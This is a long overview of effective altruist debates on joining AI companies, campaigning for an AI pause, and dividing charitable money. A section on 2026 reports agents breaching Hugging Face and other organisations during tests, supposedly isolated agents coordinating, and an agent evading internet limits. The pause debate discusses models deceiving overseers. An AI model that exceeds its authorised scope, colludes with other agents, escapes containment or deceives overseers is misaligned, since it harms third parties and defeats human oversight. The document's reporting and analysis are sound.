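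A careful company might also set an example for its competitors. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a responsible scaling policy, which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and 80,000 Hours thinks this influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies. But competitors can also copy a company that weakens its safety commitments. In February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

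Supporters often say that the companies will fill these jobs anyway, so it is better if people who worry about AI take them. 80,000 Hours doesn't find this argument very strong. Someone who gets an offer is probably better at the job than the runner-up, and the companies' high salaries and fast hiring suggest that they are short of talent. The argument also weakens the case for safety jobs. If a safety researcher is 10% better than the runner-up, she adds only about a tenth of the job's value by taking it. An engineer who makes models more capable likewise adds only part of the job's harm, and the things she would do that the runner-up would not, such as raising an alarm, matter most.

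The main argument against joining an AI company is that most of the work speeds up AI development. 80,000 Hours calls this argument "very powerful" and thinks it applies to the vast majority of jobs at these companies, including sales, marketing and fundraising. It makes an exception for jobs aimed directly at reducing catastrophic risks. Joe Rogero, who works on communications at MIRI, rejected that exception in 2025. He argued that most of the companies' safety work gives them an excuse to keep scaling and doesn't address the hard problems of alignment, so a researcher can do harm without working on capabilities.

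People may also change their views after they join. One expert whom 80,000 Hours consulted imagined someone who goes to OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, makes friends with AI researchers and comes to think the risk is overblown, without hearing an argument that would have convinced them at the start. Another had noticed that people at these companies tend to believe alignment will be fairly easy. That might be because they know more, but they also have a motive to believe it. Still, Leike and Hubinger both work at Anthropic and disagree about how hard alignment is.

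High pay, much of it in shares that employees receive only if they stay, can make it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to make departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. So the silence of people who left before then is very weak evidence that they were satisfied.

### What the experts told 80,000 Hours

Before it first published the review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance AI capabilities. It chose people it considered well informed and knew to hold a range of views. It received 11 answers, which it published in *Anonymous advice*. Four opposed such work by default, and the other seven thought some of it was worth doing, mostly under conditions.

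One of the four gave the rule "don't advance capabilities; and if you have to, make sure it's done in private". This expert imagined an alignment problem that takes 20 years to solve without a human-level AI to study, or 10 years with one. If humanity survives for five years after building such an AI, researchers can do half of the work in that time, but they need ten years beforehand for the other half, and they lose one of those ten for every year that someone brings the AI forward. A second opponent thought it unacceptable to publish advances, release models openly or make AI companies look profitable, and told readers to work only for companies that do none of these things.

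At the other extreme, one expert told students not to worry, because the vast majority of student projects don't end up mattering much. But the same expert said people should avoid work on the main obstacles to human-level AI, such as training large models more efficiently, unless it clearly helps alignment or they take careful precautions. This applied even to work that would teach them a lot.

Another expert pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would enlarge the field by about 1/6,000. If that speeds up progress in proportion, a year of work brings powerful AI forward by about an hour and a half. If an extra year of preparation removes two percentage points of extinction risk, losing an hour and a half adds about one in 300,000 to the risk, or about 27,000 expected deaths among people alive today. If an extra year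 removes only 0.1 points, the figure is about 1,300 deaths. A researcher may well do enough good to outweigh that, but being one of thousands doesn't make the harm negligible. The calculation assumes an average researcher, while another expert thought that a few top people account for much of the field's progress.

The most unusual answer came from an expert who thought the danger depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build transformative AI can deal with each other honestly and agree on rules. In this expert's view, a capabilities job at a large company would be worthwhile for someone who could, without deceiving anyone, lower by 1% the company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it, but a 0.1% reduction might be too small. An employee would probably struggle to tell which they had achieved, and the expert advised people who can't judge such social effects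 to stay out of capabilities research.

Several experts attached conditions to working inside an AI company. One would recommend a capabilities job as a way to learn, but only to people who keep friends who worry about AI and continue reading about the risk. The same expert favoured senior roles over junior ones for people who want to lobby for safety inside a company. Another advised employees to spend at least 95% of their time doing their job well, because managers listen more to criticism from people who perform well. This expert also advised them to stay financially and psychologically able to quit.

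80,000 Hours thought the 11 answers were probably a reasonable sample of the views of all 22 people. But the answers are not a poll of the field, because 80,000 Hours had picked people partly for their disagreements. Readers also can't check whether those who favoured working at AI companies worked for one.

### How the advice changed

In the original 2023 version of the review, 80,000 Hours wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "seem reasonably inclined towards safety". It listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance and security among the main advantages of working there. By August 2024, 80,000 Hours had removed that advantage from the list and warned that the hope of influencing a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

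Events at OpenAI had given 80,000 Hours reasons to reconsider its advice on working at frontier AI companies. Besides the fight over Altman and the agreements that silenced former staff, several senior people had left the team working on the alignment of superhuman AI. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power but reportedly did not provide it, and then dissolved the team. 80,000 Hours still thought a job at a frontier company was the best option for some readers, and kept its overall verdict of "it's complicated".

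Its more recent advice treats AI as more urgent. In July 2026 its job board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. In *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board's manager wrote that AI could plausibly transform the world within five years and called the situation "all-hands-on-deck". The board still lists junior jobs in those areas, largely as training for later work on AI. Before the change, about 88% of its users already clicked only or mostly on jobs relevant to AI. Experienced readers now have fewer alternatives on the board, so it matters more which AI jobs it lists, though the change is not a recommendation to join an AI company.

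80,000 Hours also now addresses people who already work at these companies. In *What should you do next?*, a page accompanying its video about OpenAI, it tells them they have rare influence that "may disappear soon" and gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees objected to the company's political activities and won some commitments. Jade Leung, who had led its governance work, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. The last two examples support working at an AI company mainly as preparation for work elsewhere.

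### The dispute over the job board

In 2023 Remmelt Ellen, an organiser in the AI safety community, complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed positions such as IT support at OpenAI and product manager at Anthropic. The board described its listings as "handpicked" to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. 80,000 Hours removed one job, and Ellen made his complaint public in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024).

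He argued that even the safety jobs at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do harm, for four reasons. Safety researchers can't catch up with engineers who keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world. Techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies sell them. Competition pushes companies to focus on products, and managers can assign staff to work they never agreed to do. A visible safety team helps a company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and attract customers.

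The argument depends mostly on the first reason. Safety research might do enough good to outweigh the other three harms if researchers can make progress, but it has little benefit if nobody can contain these systems. Geoffrey Miller later stated the same assumption explicitly in another thread. He saw no serious reason to think that anyone could reliably align a superintelligence, and concluded that all safety research at companies trying to build one is safety-washing.

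Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 career review, replied that 80,000 Hours disagreed and that working at an AI company could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles". He referred Ellen to the review and to the experts' answers. Ellen objected that many visitors click through to a job advertisement without reading either. The board's links to the review had in fact disappeared by accident a few weeks earlier. 80,000 Hours restored them and removed another of the jobs Ellen had questioned, a prompt engineer role.

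A commenter on Ellen's post defended working at AI companies, arguing that colleagues come to share beliefs, so a persuasive employee who keeps warning of disaster can change what the whole company thinks. The commenter thought even capabilities jobs were probably worth taking, because colleagues can dismiss a safety specialist's fears more easily than an engineer's. But the same social pressure can change the newcomer's mind, and newcomers are usually outnumbered.

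The argument resumed after OpenAI's agreements with departing staff became public. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) argued that OpenAI had been too manipulative and reckless for effective altruists to keep sending it people. Raemon accepted that some people with a strong moral compass and a plan for dealing with the company might do good there, but thought a public job board was a bad way to find them.

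The manager of the 80,000 Hours job board answered that a listing was not an endorsement and that the board now included only security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI. Security work is useful even at a reckless company, because it is better to keep other people from getting its models. Raemon asked how 80,000 Hours would know if OpenAI had relabelled product work as alignment. The manager said he would reconsider listing a team's jobs if the team published no relevant safety research within about a year. Outsiders can check whether a team meets that standard, although a team could meet it with research that makes little difference.

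One reader questioned whether anyone who would do good work in an OpenAI safety job needs 80,000 Hours to tell them it exists. This seems the best argument for removing those listings, because it doesn't depend on how dangerous OpenAI is. Anyone suited to the work has almost certainly heard of the company, so the listing mainly makes 80,000 Hours appear to endorse OpenAI. The argument is weaker for security specialists, who might never have thought of applying.

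80,000 Hours kept listing the jobs but rewrote its warnings about OpenAI. In the comments on Raemon's post, Ellen pointed out that it still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic. The job board's manager has since said that the board lists no capabilities jobs at frontier companies, a narrower policy than Hilton's reply implied.

### Mechanize

Three former Epoch AI researchers went further than taking jobs at an AI company and founded their own, Mechanize, to automate work. When it launched, Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause in AI development who had long been active in effective altruism, called co-founder Matthew Barnett a "sellout and traitor" on social media. Barnett replied on the EA Forum that he still considered himself an effective altruist because he believed in using evidence to improve the world, prioritizing larger problems, and giving moral weight to foreigners and animals. He thought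 that slowing down AI had become a "sacred" value for much of the community.

Critics made two accusations, that speeding up automation is dangerous and that the founders had betrayed the people who paid for their earlier work. On the second, one forum member claimed that Barnett had taken money from funders who wanted to slow AI down and was using the results to speed it up. Others corrected this, saying the funders had wanted to understand trends in AI without accidentally accelerating it. Barnett said the company was new and separately funded, and that it had no plans to make meaningful use of Epoch's data or tools. A critic found the word "meaningful" too vague, but nobody produced evidence that Barnett had misused anything.

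Several people who disagreed with Barnett about AI still defended him. One noted that he had argued publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, so he could hardly have betrayed a cause he had never supported. This is a good defence against the charge of selling out, but it doesn't show that Mechanize is harmless. A more careful critic, Chris Leong, objected that the company had damaged trust. If forecasters are free to use what they learned on a safety grant to start a company that accelerates AI, funders will hesitate to support forecasters with unpopular opinions, which would be a loss even if every founder acted honestly.

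### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, formerly ARC Evals, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into real organisations during badly configured tests.

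These incidents support critics who doubt that safety staff can keep control of what their companies build, especially because the incidents happened during evaluations meant to reduce risk. Defenders can reply that the companies disclosed what went wrong and that internal tests sometimes change decisions. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled a planned public release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Without safety staff, those tests might not have happened. But neither the incidents nor the cancelled release shows how many accidents there would have been if people worried about AI had refused to work there. The number of disclosures also does not show which company is safest, because a company that looks harder and reports honestly will disclose more.

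Anthropic now has the position at the frontier that its supporters wanted for it. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the highest score on its general index in September 2026. This may bring the influence they hoped for, but Anthropic has also gone beyond keeping pace with its competitors, who must now try to overtake it. In 2024, the website AI Lab Watch gave Anthropic the best score for avoiding extreme risks. That ranking compared the companies with each other, so the best of them could still have been too dangerous.

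Karnofsky has studied AI risk for years and considers the odds of doing good barely better than even, but his move to Anthropic shows that he still thinks working there is worthwhile. The move is weak evidence that he is right, because his wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and has shares in the company, so his family gains if it succeeds. But it doesn't clearly show that his values changed, because he had already tried to influence an AI company from within when he joined OpenAI's board, four years before Anthropic existed.

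NDTV reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned before his shares vested and warned that AI could kill all humans. His resignation shows that money doesn't stop everyone from leaving. Critics of working at AI companies can cite him as an insider who lost faith, and defenders can answer that the press paid attention because he had worked at one. One case is weak evidence for either side, since employees who stay because they are satisfied, or because they have stopped worrying, rarely make the news. Better evidence would be the share of each company's safety staff who leave, and what those who stay believed when they joined.

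## Does campaigning for a pause or for regulation help or backfire?

People who don't trust AI companies to restrain themselves can ask governments to restrain them. The leaders at the 2026 summit ranked advocacy among the fields that most needed more resources. Other effective altruists think this campaigning does harm. Some believe a pause in AI development would make catastrophe more likely. Others would welcome a pause but think demanding one makes governments less likely to pass any safety law.

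### What the campaigners want

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute asked governments to impose a moratorium if this pause could not happen quickly. A draft bill published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both the letter and a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, to prohibit superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely.

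Most campaigners want more than six months. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, wants work on the most advanced models halted worldwide until it is safe to continue. She thinks a model's developer should have to show that it is safe, instead of critics having to show that it is dangerous, as they do now. Campaigners also expect the extra time to help alignment researchers, and they point out that a pause is popular. In polls of American adults after the letter came out, YouGov found 58 to 61% in favour of a pause, and Rethink Priorities found 51%.

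Manheim (2023), in *What's in a Pause?*, proposed a moratorium based on treaties. Countries would ban some models, require approval for others and let anyone release the rest, and they would relax the rules as experts came to agree that certain systems were safe. He wanted every country to immediately pass a law banning systems larger than GPT-4 from 2025 unless an international body had reviewed them. But he couldn't support any existing proposal for a pause, partly because nobody could monitor or enforce one. He also thought that a company or country that paused alone would give the least responsible developers an advantage. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed that a pause on large training runs was necessary and should rest on an international agreement.

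### The 2023 debate

The EA Forum held a week of debate about a pause in September 2023. According to *Pause For Thought*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, everyone who took part thought AI was dangerous, but nobody would defend the letter's six-month pause, although many of them had signed it. Most people expected companies to need more than six months to prepare their next big model anyway, so a pause might cost them no time at all. Alexander grouped the more ambitious proposals into three types:

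| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical pause | The leading developers stop just before AI becomes dangerous, for slightly less time than their lead over less careful rivals | Nobody knows when that moment will come or how long the lead is |
| Regulatory pause | Developers stop until a regulator is ready to review new models | A deceptive model might fool the regulator |
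| Total stop | Governments ban more advanced AI altogether | Chips and training methods improve until people can train dangerous AI on ordinary computers |

If the West leads China by two years, the ideal surgical pause lasts just under two years. But if the lead is actually six months, the same pause leaves China about a year and a half ahead. Alexander thought the usual faults of regulators could be an advantage with AI. American drug regulators do great harm by delaying useful medicines, but the medicines they approve are mostly safe, and someone who fears extinction might gladly accept the same tradeoff for AI.

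The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the main case against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She argued that engineers almost never get a complex system right the first time, so they need to see it misbehave, correct it and try again. A pause would limit alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought people could already align pretty well. She treated the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 as an earlier "pause". Researchers had no general-purpose AI to study then, and in her view they produced theory that did little good and may have misled the field.

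Critics on the forum objected that GPT-4's good behaviour might not be evidence of alignment, because a model could please the people who control it while pursuing other goals. Belrose answered that developers can read and change everything inside a neural network, unlike a brain. She expected training to remove a secret murder plot, because training adjusts every part of the network towards better answers and the plot would not improve them. A commenter replied that planning and gaining knowledge do improve a model's answers, and that a model good at both might come to seek power. The commenter added that current tools could not reliably distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that behaves well only in training.

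This led to a dispute about evidence in the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*. One reader pointed out that nobody had ever built a dangerously deceptive AI, and wanted to wait for evidence before pausing. Another answered that the most direct way to get such evidence is to build the system, which could be the disaster itself. A claim of danger that nobody is allowed to test could justify stopping anything, but the critics of a pause were proposing to run the test by building the system. The practical compromise is to look for deception in weaker models, which requires some access to models capable of it.

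Belrose also argued that progress would jump when a pause ended, because chips would keep improving during the pause and companies would then start using the better ones all at once. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, so it grows 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty, but only about 15% in six months. The argument is therefore strong against a long pause that ends suddenly, but weak against a short one. A government could lift a long pause in stages, but Belrose doubted that politicians would manage this carefully.

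Finally, she expected less careful developers to take the lead. Researchers who cared least about safety would join illegal companies or companies in countries that had not paused, and other governments would invest more while they could catch up. Manheim replied that treaties have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons and stopped the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and that most treaties do some good even when they fall short. Another participant, Gerald Monroe, persuaded him that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than the nuclear comparison had suggested.

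The two sides could settle much of this disagreement with better forecasts. After the debate, Manheim was convinced that the vast majority of it was about predictions and not values. Suppose a year's pause removes two percentage points of risk by giving researchers more time, and having a less careful developer in the lead would add ten points. The pause then does more good than harm if it raises the chance of a less careful developer taking the lead by less than 20 percentage points.

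Belrose objected that even a successful pause would need a global authority to enforce it, which she thought would create an unacceptable risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, warned that a temporary pause might become indefinite, as some other moratoria have, and that enforcing it would require ever harsher measures. Alexander called the fear of a world dictatorship silly, because treaties usually fail by being too weak. He was more worried about never getting AI at all. He estimated about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world, but at least a 50% chance of extinction or severe decline within a century without AI. He concluded that short, carefully designed pauses could still be worthwhile.

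Belrose, the debate's main opponent of a pause, also said in the comments that regulation that could stop particular models based on tests of dangerous capabilities "sounds good to me". Belrose added that a general slowdown was harder to argue against than a moratorium.

### Promises to stop at a set danger level

Under a scaling policy like the one Anthropic adopted in 2023, a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises to stop if it finds one that its safeguards can't handle. Under a pause, development stops first and resumes only when someone has shown that it is safe. A company following a scaling policy can therefore go ahead with a model whose dangers no test reveals, which a pause should prevent.

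The EA Forum's *AI moratorium* page lists Evan Hubinger's October 2023 post on responsible scaling policies (RSPs), *RSPs are pauses done right*. During the debate week, an anonymous researcher at an AI company also argued for conditional pauses. Supporters of this approach say that a later pause gives researchers stronger models to study, and that people will be more willing to stop once they have seen clear signs of danger.

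Pause advocates answer that nobody knows where the last safe point is, and that stopping one step before superintelligence leaves no margin for error. They also want to start campaigning early because they can't predict how long winning a pause will take. They dislike relying on a test that the company designs, marks and can abandon. Some accuse colleagues of dishonesty for endorsing these policies in public while privately believing that a saner world would stop. Another worry is that politicians who hear only the moderate proposal may adopt it and think they have dealt with the problem. Animal-rights abolitionists object to campaigns for better hen cages on the same grounds.

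Karnofsky took a middle position in *We’re Not Ready*. He had no settled view on which policy to campaign for, but he thought whether a pause did good could depend on its details. He thought a pause would be bad if presidents imposed it through executive orders that the other party would probably cancel, enforcement was patchy, and it had no effect on chips or training methods.

In 2026 the advocates' prediction about voluntary promises largely came true. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic's February rewrite means the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This supports the view that competition overrides company promises. But the new condition also reflects the worry, shared by Manheim and Belrose, that a careful developer who stops alone lets someone else take the lead. Both arguments support rules that bind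 every company.

OpenAI's policy has a danger level called "Critical". According to Axios' September 2026 report *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach it for cyberattacks. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after announcing this, but reserved its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Supporters can say the policy led to real restrictions, though reaching the danger level did not halt the release.

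OpenAI did stop some work, but in response to accidents. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September, after an agent in training got around limits on its internet access, OpenAI decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. So a leading company will sometimes pause without a law, but it decides when to start again, and its competitors carry on. Within a week, Google had announced a new flagship model (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*).

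### Does campaigning put people off?

In *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, Clare (2023) compared pause campaigners with people who oppose new housing near their homes. Those people demand that new homes be affordable, attractive and harmless to wildlife, which is hard to object to, and rarely say they are against housing. The comparison suggests that campaigners could slow AI more effectively by asking for reasonable safety conditions than for a halt. Some supporters of PauseAI reply that laws are slow and often ineffective, and that their real aim is to make the AI industry disreputable, which would make it lose money and talented staff.

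Critics also worry that public pressure will lead companies to choose safety work for how it looks rather than how much it helps, and that officials who listen to experts who advise them quietly will stop listening once activists use the same arguments. Campaigners answer that radical groups make moderate ones look reasonable. Animal advocates have long worked this way, with some protesting against a meat company while others negotiate with it.

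Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested that claim on other movements in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), which reports two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and about another group in the same movement, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied. People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates seemed less radical by comparison. Radical demands did not produce this effect. PauseAI makes a radical demand but campaigns mostly through lawful protest, so the result counts against the idea that asking for a pause makes milder regulation more popular.

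A British study found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted a London motorway for a week in 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to about 53%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The study had no control group, so other news could have contributed. Radical groups may lose support themselves, however. *The Activist's Dilemma*, a 2020 paper by Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, reports six experiments in which people were less supportive of movements that used extreme methods such as blocking highways.

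None of these studies was about AI, and the closest evidence concerns campaigners' message rather than their tactics. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post, cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about AI's immediate harms. The post also reports that three people at the campaign group ControlAI used the extinction argument to persuade over a hundred parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. This is good evidence that campaigners don't always lose access to politicians by giving blunt warnings, though a politician risks much less by making a public statement than by voting for a law.

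Violence could do far more damage than an unpopular slogan. Transformer's article *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the man involved in a 2026 attack had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. One case can't show whether the campaign made violence more likely, but opponents can still use it against peaceful campaigners.

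Campaigning for a worldwide halt could do more harm than good if it makes moderate laws less likely to pass. Suppose a halt would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points and a licensing law would cut it by one. A campaign that raises the chance of a halt by three percentage points would then lower the risk by 0.15 points. If the campaign also made the licensing law more than 15 percentage points less likely to pass, it would raise the risk overall. No study has measured how campaigning affects the chance of a halt or of moderate laws for AI.

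### The politics of 2026

In *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, Noor reported that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill in the US Congress in March 2026 for a moratorium on building data centres for AI. The moratorium would partly address Belrose's complaint that pause proposals ignore hardware, but chip designers could keep improving their products, so computing power could still jump when it ended.

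Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" and warned that a moratorium would crash the AI market. He also thought AI was going fairly well, so starting again from a different position would probably be worse. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* objects that a pause is meant to buy time to improve the present situation, and that people ask for one because they think the milder policies he prefers are inadequate. The reply is right about what a pause is for, but it doesn't answer his political objection, because a campaign can make enemies without buying any time.

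In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further with *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal regulator has set rules and can review models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The act's definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, so the ban could apply to AI no smarter than people. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the act would also require the United States to seek international agreements against building superintelligence anywhere.

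Company leaders and staff have called for a slower pace too. Employees published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July, and Dario Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised to match that. This falls well short of a pause, but it counts against the fear that activism would make companies unwilling to discuss slowing down, although the accidents of that summer probably influenced them more than the protests did.

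President Trump rejected the idea of guardrails within days, as Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs*. At the end of September, he and six technology executives signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

The critics who predicted polarisation can point out that the politicians behind both bills are on the left and that a Republican president opposes restrictions. In 2023, one pause campaigner had feared the reverse, that Trump would endorse a pause and his opponents would turn against it. But the split isn't complete, since the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. There is also no good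 evidence that campaigners caused the president's opposition, as he has also said he doesn't want to slow American companies down. Polling the same voters before and after they heard about a pause would provide better evidence than looking at who sponsored a bill.

One commenter on *Shift resources to advocacy now* argued that bipartisan advocacy is harmless, but that an executive order on AI had made further laws harder to pass. President Biden signed such an order in 2023, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The order didn't impose a pause, but its revocation supports Karnofsky's point that a policy that depends on one party may not last.

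The accidents have changed some people's minds in unexpected ways. The pause advocate who wrote *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* thought the accidents had made a pause or slowdown fairly likely, but became warier of one after talking with a contributor to Anima Labs.

No government imposed a pause after 2023, so alignment researchers got the stronger models that Belrose wanted them to have. But those models broke into real organisations, which makes her confidence that alignment was going well look premature. She could answer that developers found these faults while they could still correct them, as her argument predicts.

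Her forecasts about what a pause would do remain untested. OpenAI's two-week pause was too short to show whether alignment research would stagnate, which would take years to see, or whether progress would jump afterwards, since chips improve by only about 1% in two weeks at the rate she assumed. Her prediction that major powers would not agree to a worldwide halt has held so far. In September the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, but neither has agreed to stop building more powerful AI.

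## How are money and attention divided when people disagree?

Donors have to decide where to send this year's money even though nobody has settled whether a pause in AI development would help or how much a hen's pain counts. A funder can split its budget among several outlooks, simulate a vote or a negotiation among people who hold them, or leave the choice to individual donors.

### Splitting the budget

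In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained how Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, splits its budget. Worldview diversification means putting substantial money behind each worldview the funder finds highly plausible, though not necessarily in equal amounts.

He began with the case against splitting money between causes. On his 2016 figures, someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a person's will think campaigns against cages do 10,000 times as much good per dollar as bed nets. Someone who values the hen's year at a hundredth as much will think they do 100 times as much, and someone who gives hens no moral weight will think the campaigns do no good. The two causes come out about equal only within a narrow range of values, so one of them is probably far better. A funder who cares only about expected value therefore has reason to give all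 its money to whichever cause it guesses is better.

Karnofsky's main reason for dividing money among worldviews was that returns diminish. He guessed that beyond a certain point, ten times as much money for a cause like farm animal welfare or AI risk would do only about twice as much good. Suppose a funder has ten equal portions of money and ten worldviews, one of which looks five times as good as each of the others. Giving one portion to each worldview does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while giving all ten to the best one does only 2 × 5 = 10.

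On these numbers, concentrating the money does more good than dividing it once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, and the comparison with hens produced gaps of a factor of 100 or more. Karnofsky accepted that the argument for dividing it fails when one option is better by orders of magnitude. But he didn't trust such extreme estimates, and tended to think the plausible worldviews had roughly similar expected value. He said he found this kind of uncertainty hard to model formally, so the argument relies heavily on his judgement.

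Karnofsky's other argument doesn't need a common measure of good. If people with different values negotiated before they knew which of them would be rich, they might agree that anyone who ended up with vastly more money than the rest would support everyone's favourite causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would then achieve half as much by her own standards as she could have, but the others would gain far more by theirs. Karnofsky also saw practical benefits, since a funder that already has staff in several fields can move money quickly if its views change.

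A split budget can pay for projects that work against each other. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving has a new fund for economic growth in poorer countries and also funds farm animal welfare, although people tend to eat more meat as they get richer. In a more extreme, hypothetical case, a funder who is unsure about an AI pause gives $5 million to campaigners for it and $5 million to their opponents. Each grant looks good under the worldview that supports it, but together they may have no effect.

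### Votes and bargains

In a moral parliament, each outlook gets seats in proportion to the donor's credence in it. Suppose a donor gives 45 seats to an outlook that favours global health, 35 to one that favours AI safety and 20 to one that favours animals. Under majority rule, the AI and animal delegates can vote together and leave global health with nothing, although the donor finds that outlook the most plausible. If each outlook instead spends its own share, global health gets 45% of the money. The main objection to a parliament is that the result depends on the voting rule, and the donor's credences don't determine which rule to use. Rethink Priorities offers a moral parliament tool. Davis (2025) reports that users can now adapt it to essentially any worldview and set of projects, though they still have to supply the credences.

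Bargaining can help people with different outlooks find projects that several of them like. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing money into "buckets" for different worldviews, partly according to credence and the total value at stake, and allowing for "fairness agreements" between them. Suppose one group of funders favours health and another favours AI, and each controls $10 million. Each group thinks its favourite project would do 10 units of good per $10 million and pandemic prevention would do 7. If each funds its favourite, it counts 10 units of good from that project. If both fund pandemic prevention, each counts 14, assuming returns don't diminish. Similarly, the two sides of the pause dispute could put their $10 million into information security instead of cancelling each other out.

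The terms of a bargain depend on what each side would do without a deal, so one side could get better terms by threatening to fund something the others hate. Within a single foundation, nobody is really negotiating, so staff have to decide what a fair deal would have been. People who disagree about the causes may disagree about that too.

### Letting donors choose

EA Funds runs separate funds for global health, animals, the long-term future and movement building, and donors choose which ones to support. Donors don't have to agree on how to divide a common budget, but those with more money have more influence, whether or not they have better arguments.

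A large funder can also undo a small donor's choice. If it plans to fill whatever gap remains in a fund's budget, a donor who gives that fund $1 million frees $1 million for the large funder to spend elsewhere. *EA Funds a simple analysis of grants* suggests that EA Funds grew between 2020 and 2022 partly because money from FTX's foundation allowed Open Philanthropy to give more to it. The global health fund, which relied mainly on direct donations, did not grow. Open Philanthropy was increasing its support for global health through GiveWell instead, from $100 million in 2020 to $300 million in 2021. The size of each fund is therefore only weak evidence of what ordinary donors wanted.

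### Where the money goes

*Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* gives the best recent estimate of spending across the movement, made using unpublished figures and some help from Claude. Its categories don't exactly match those in the EA Survey and the 2024 survey of leaders, so only large differences between its figures and the survey results mean much.

| Cause | Estimated share of money | Share members wanted, 2024 | Share leaders wanted, 2024 |
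|---|---|---|---|
| Global health (surveys: near-term human causes) | about 50% | 35% | 23% |
| Catastrophic risks (surveys: longtermist causes) | about 30% | 33% | 45% |
| Animals | about 10% | 23% | 24% |

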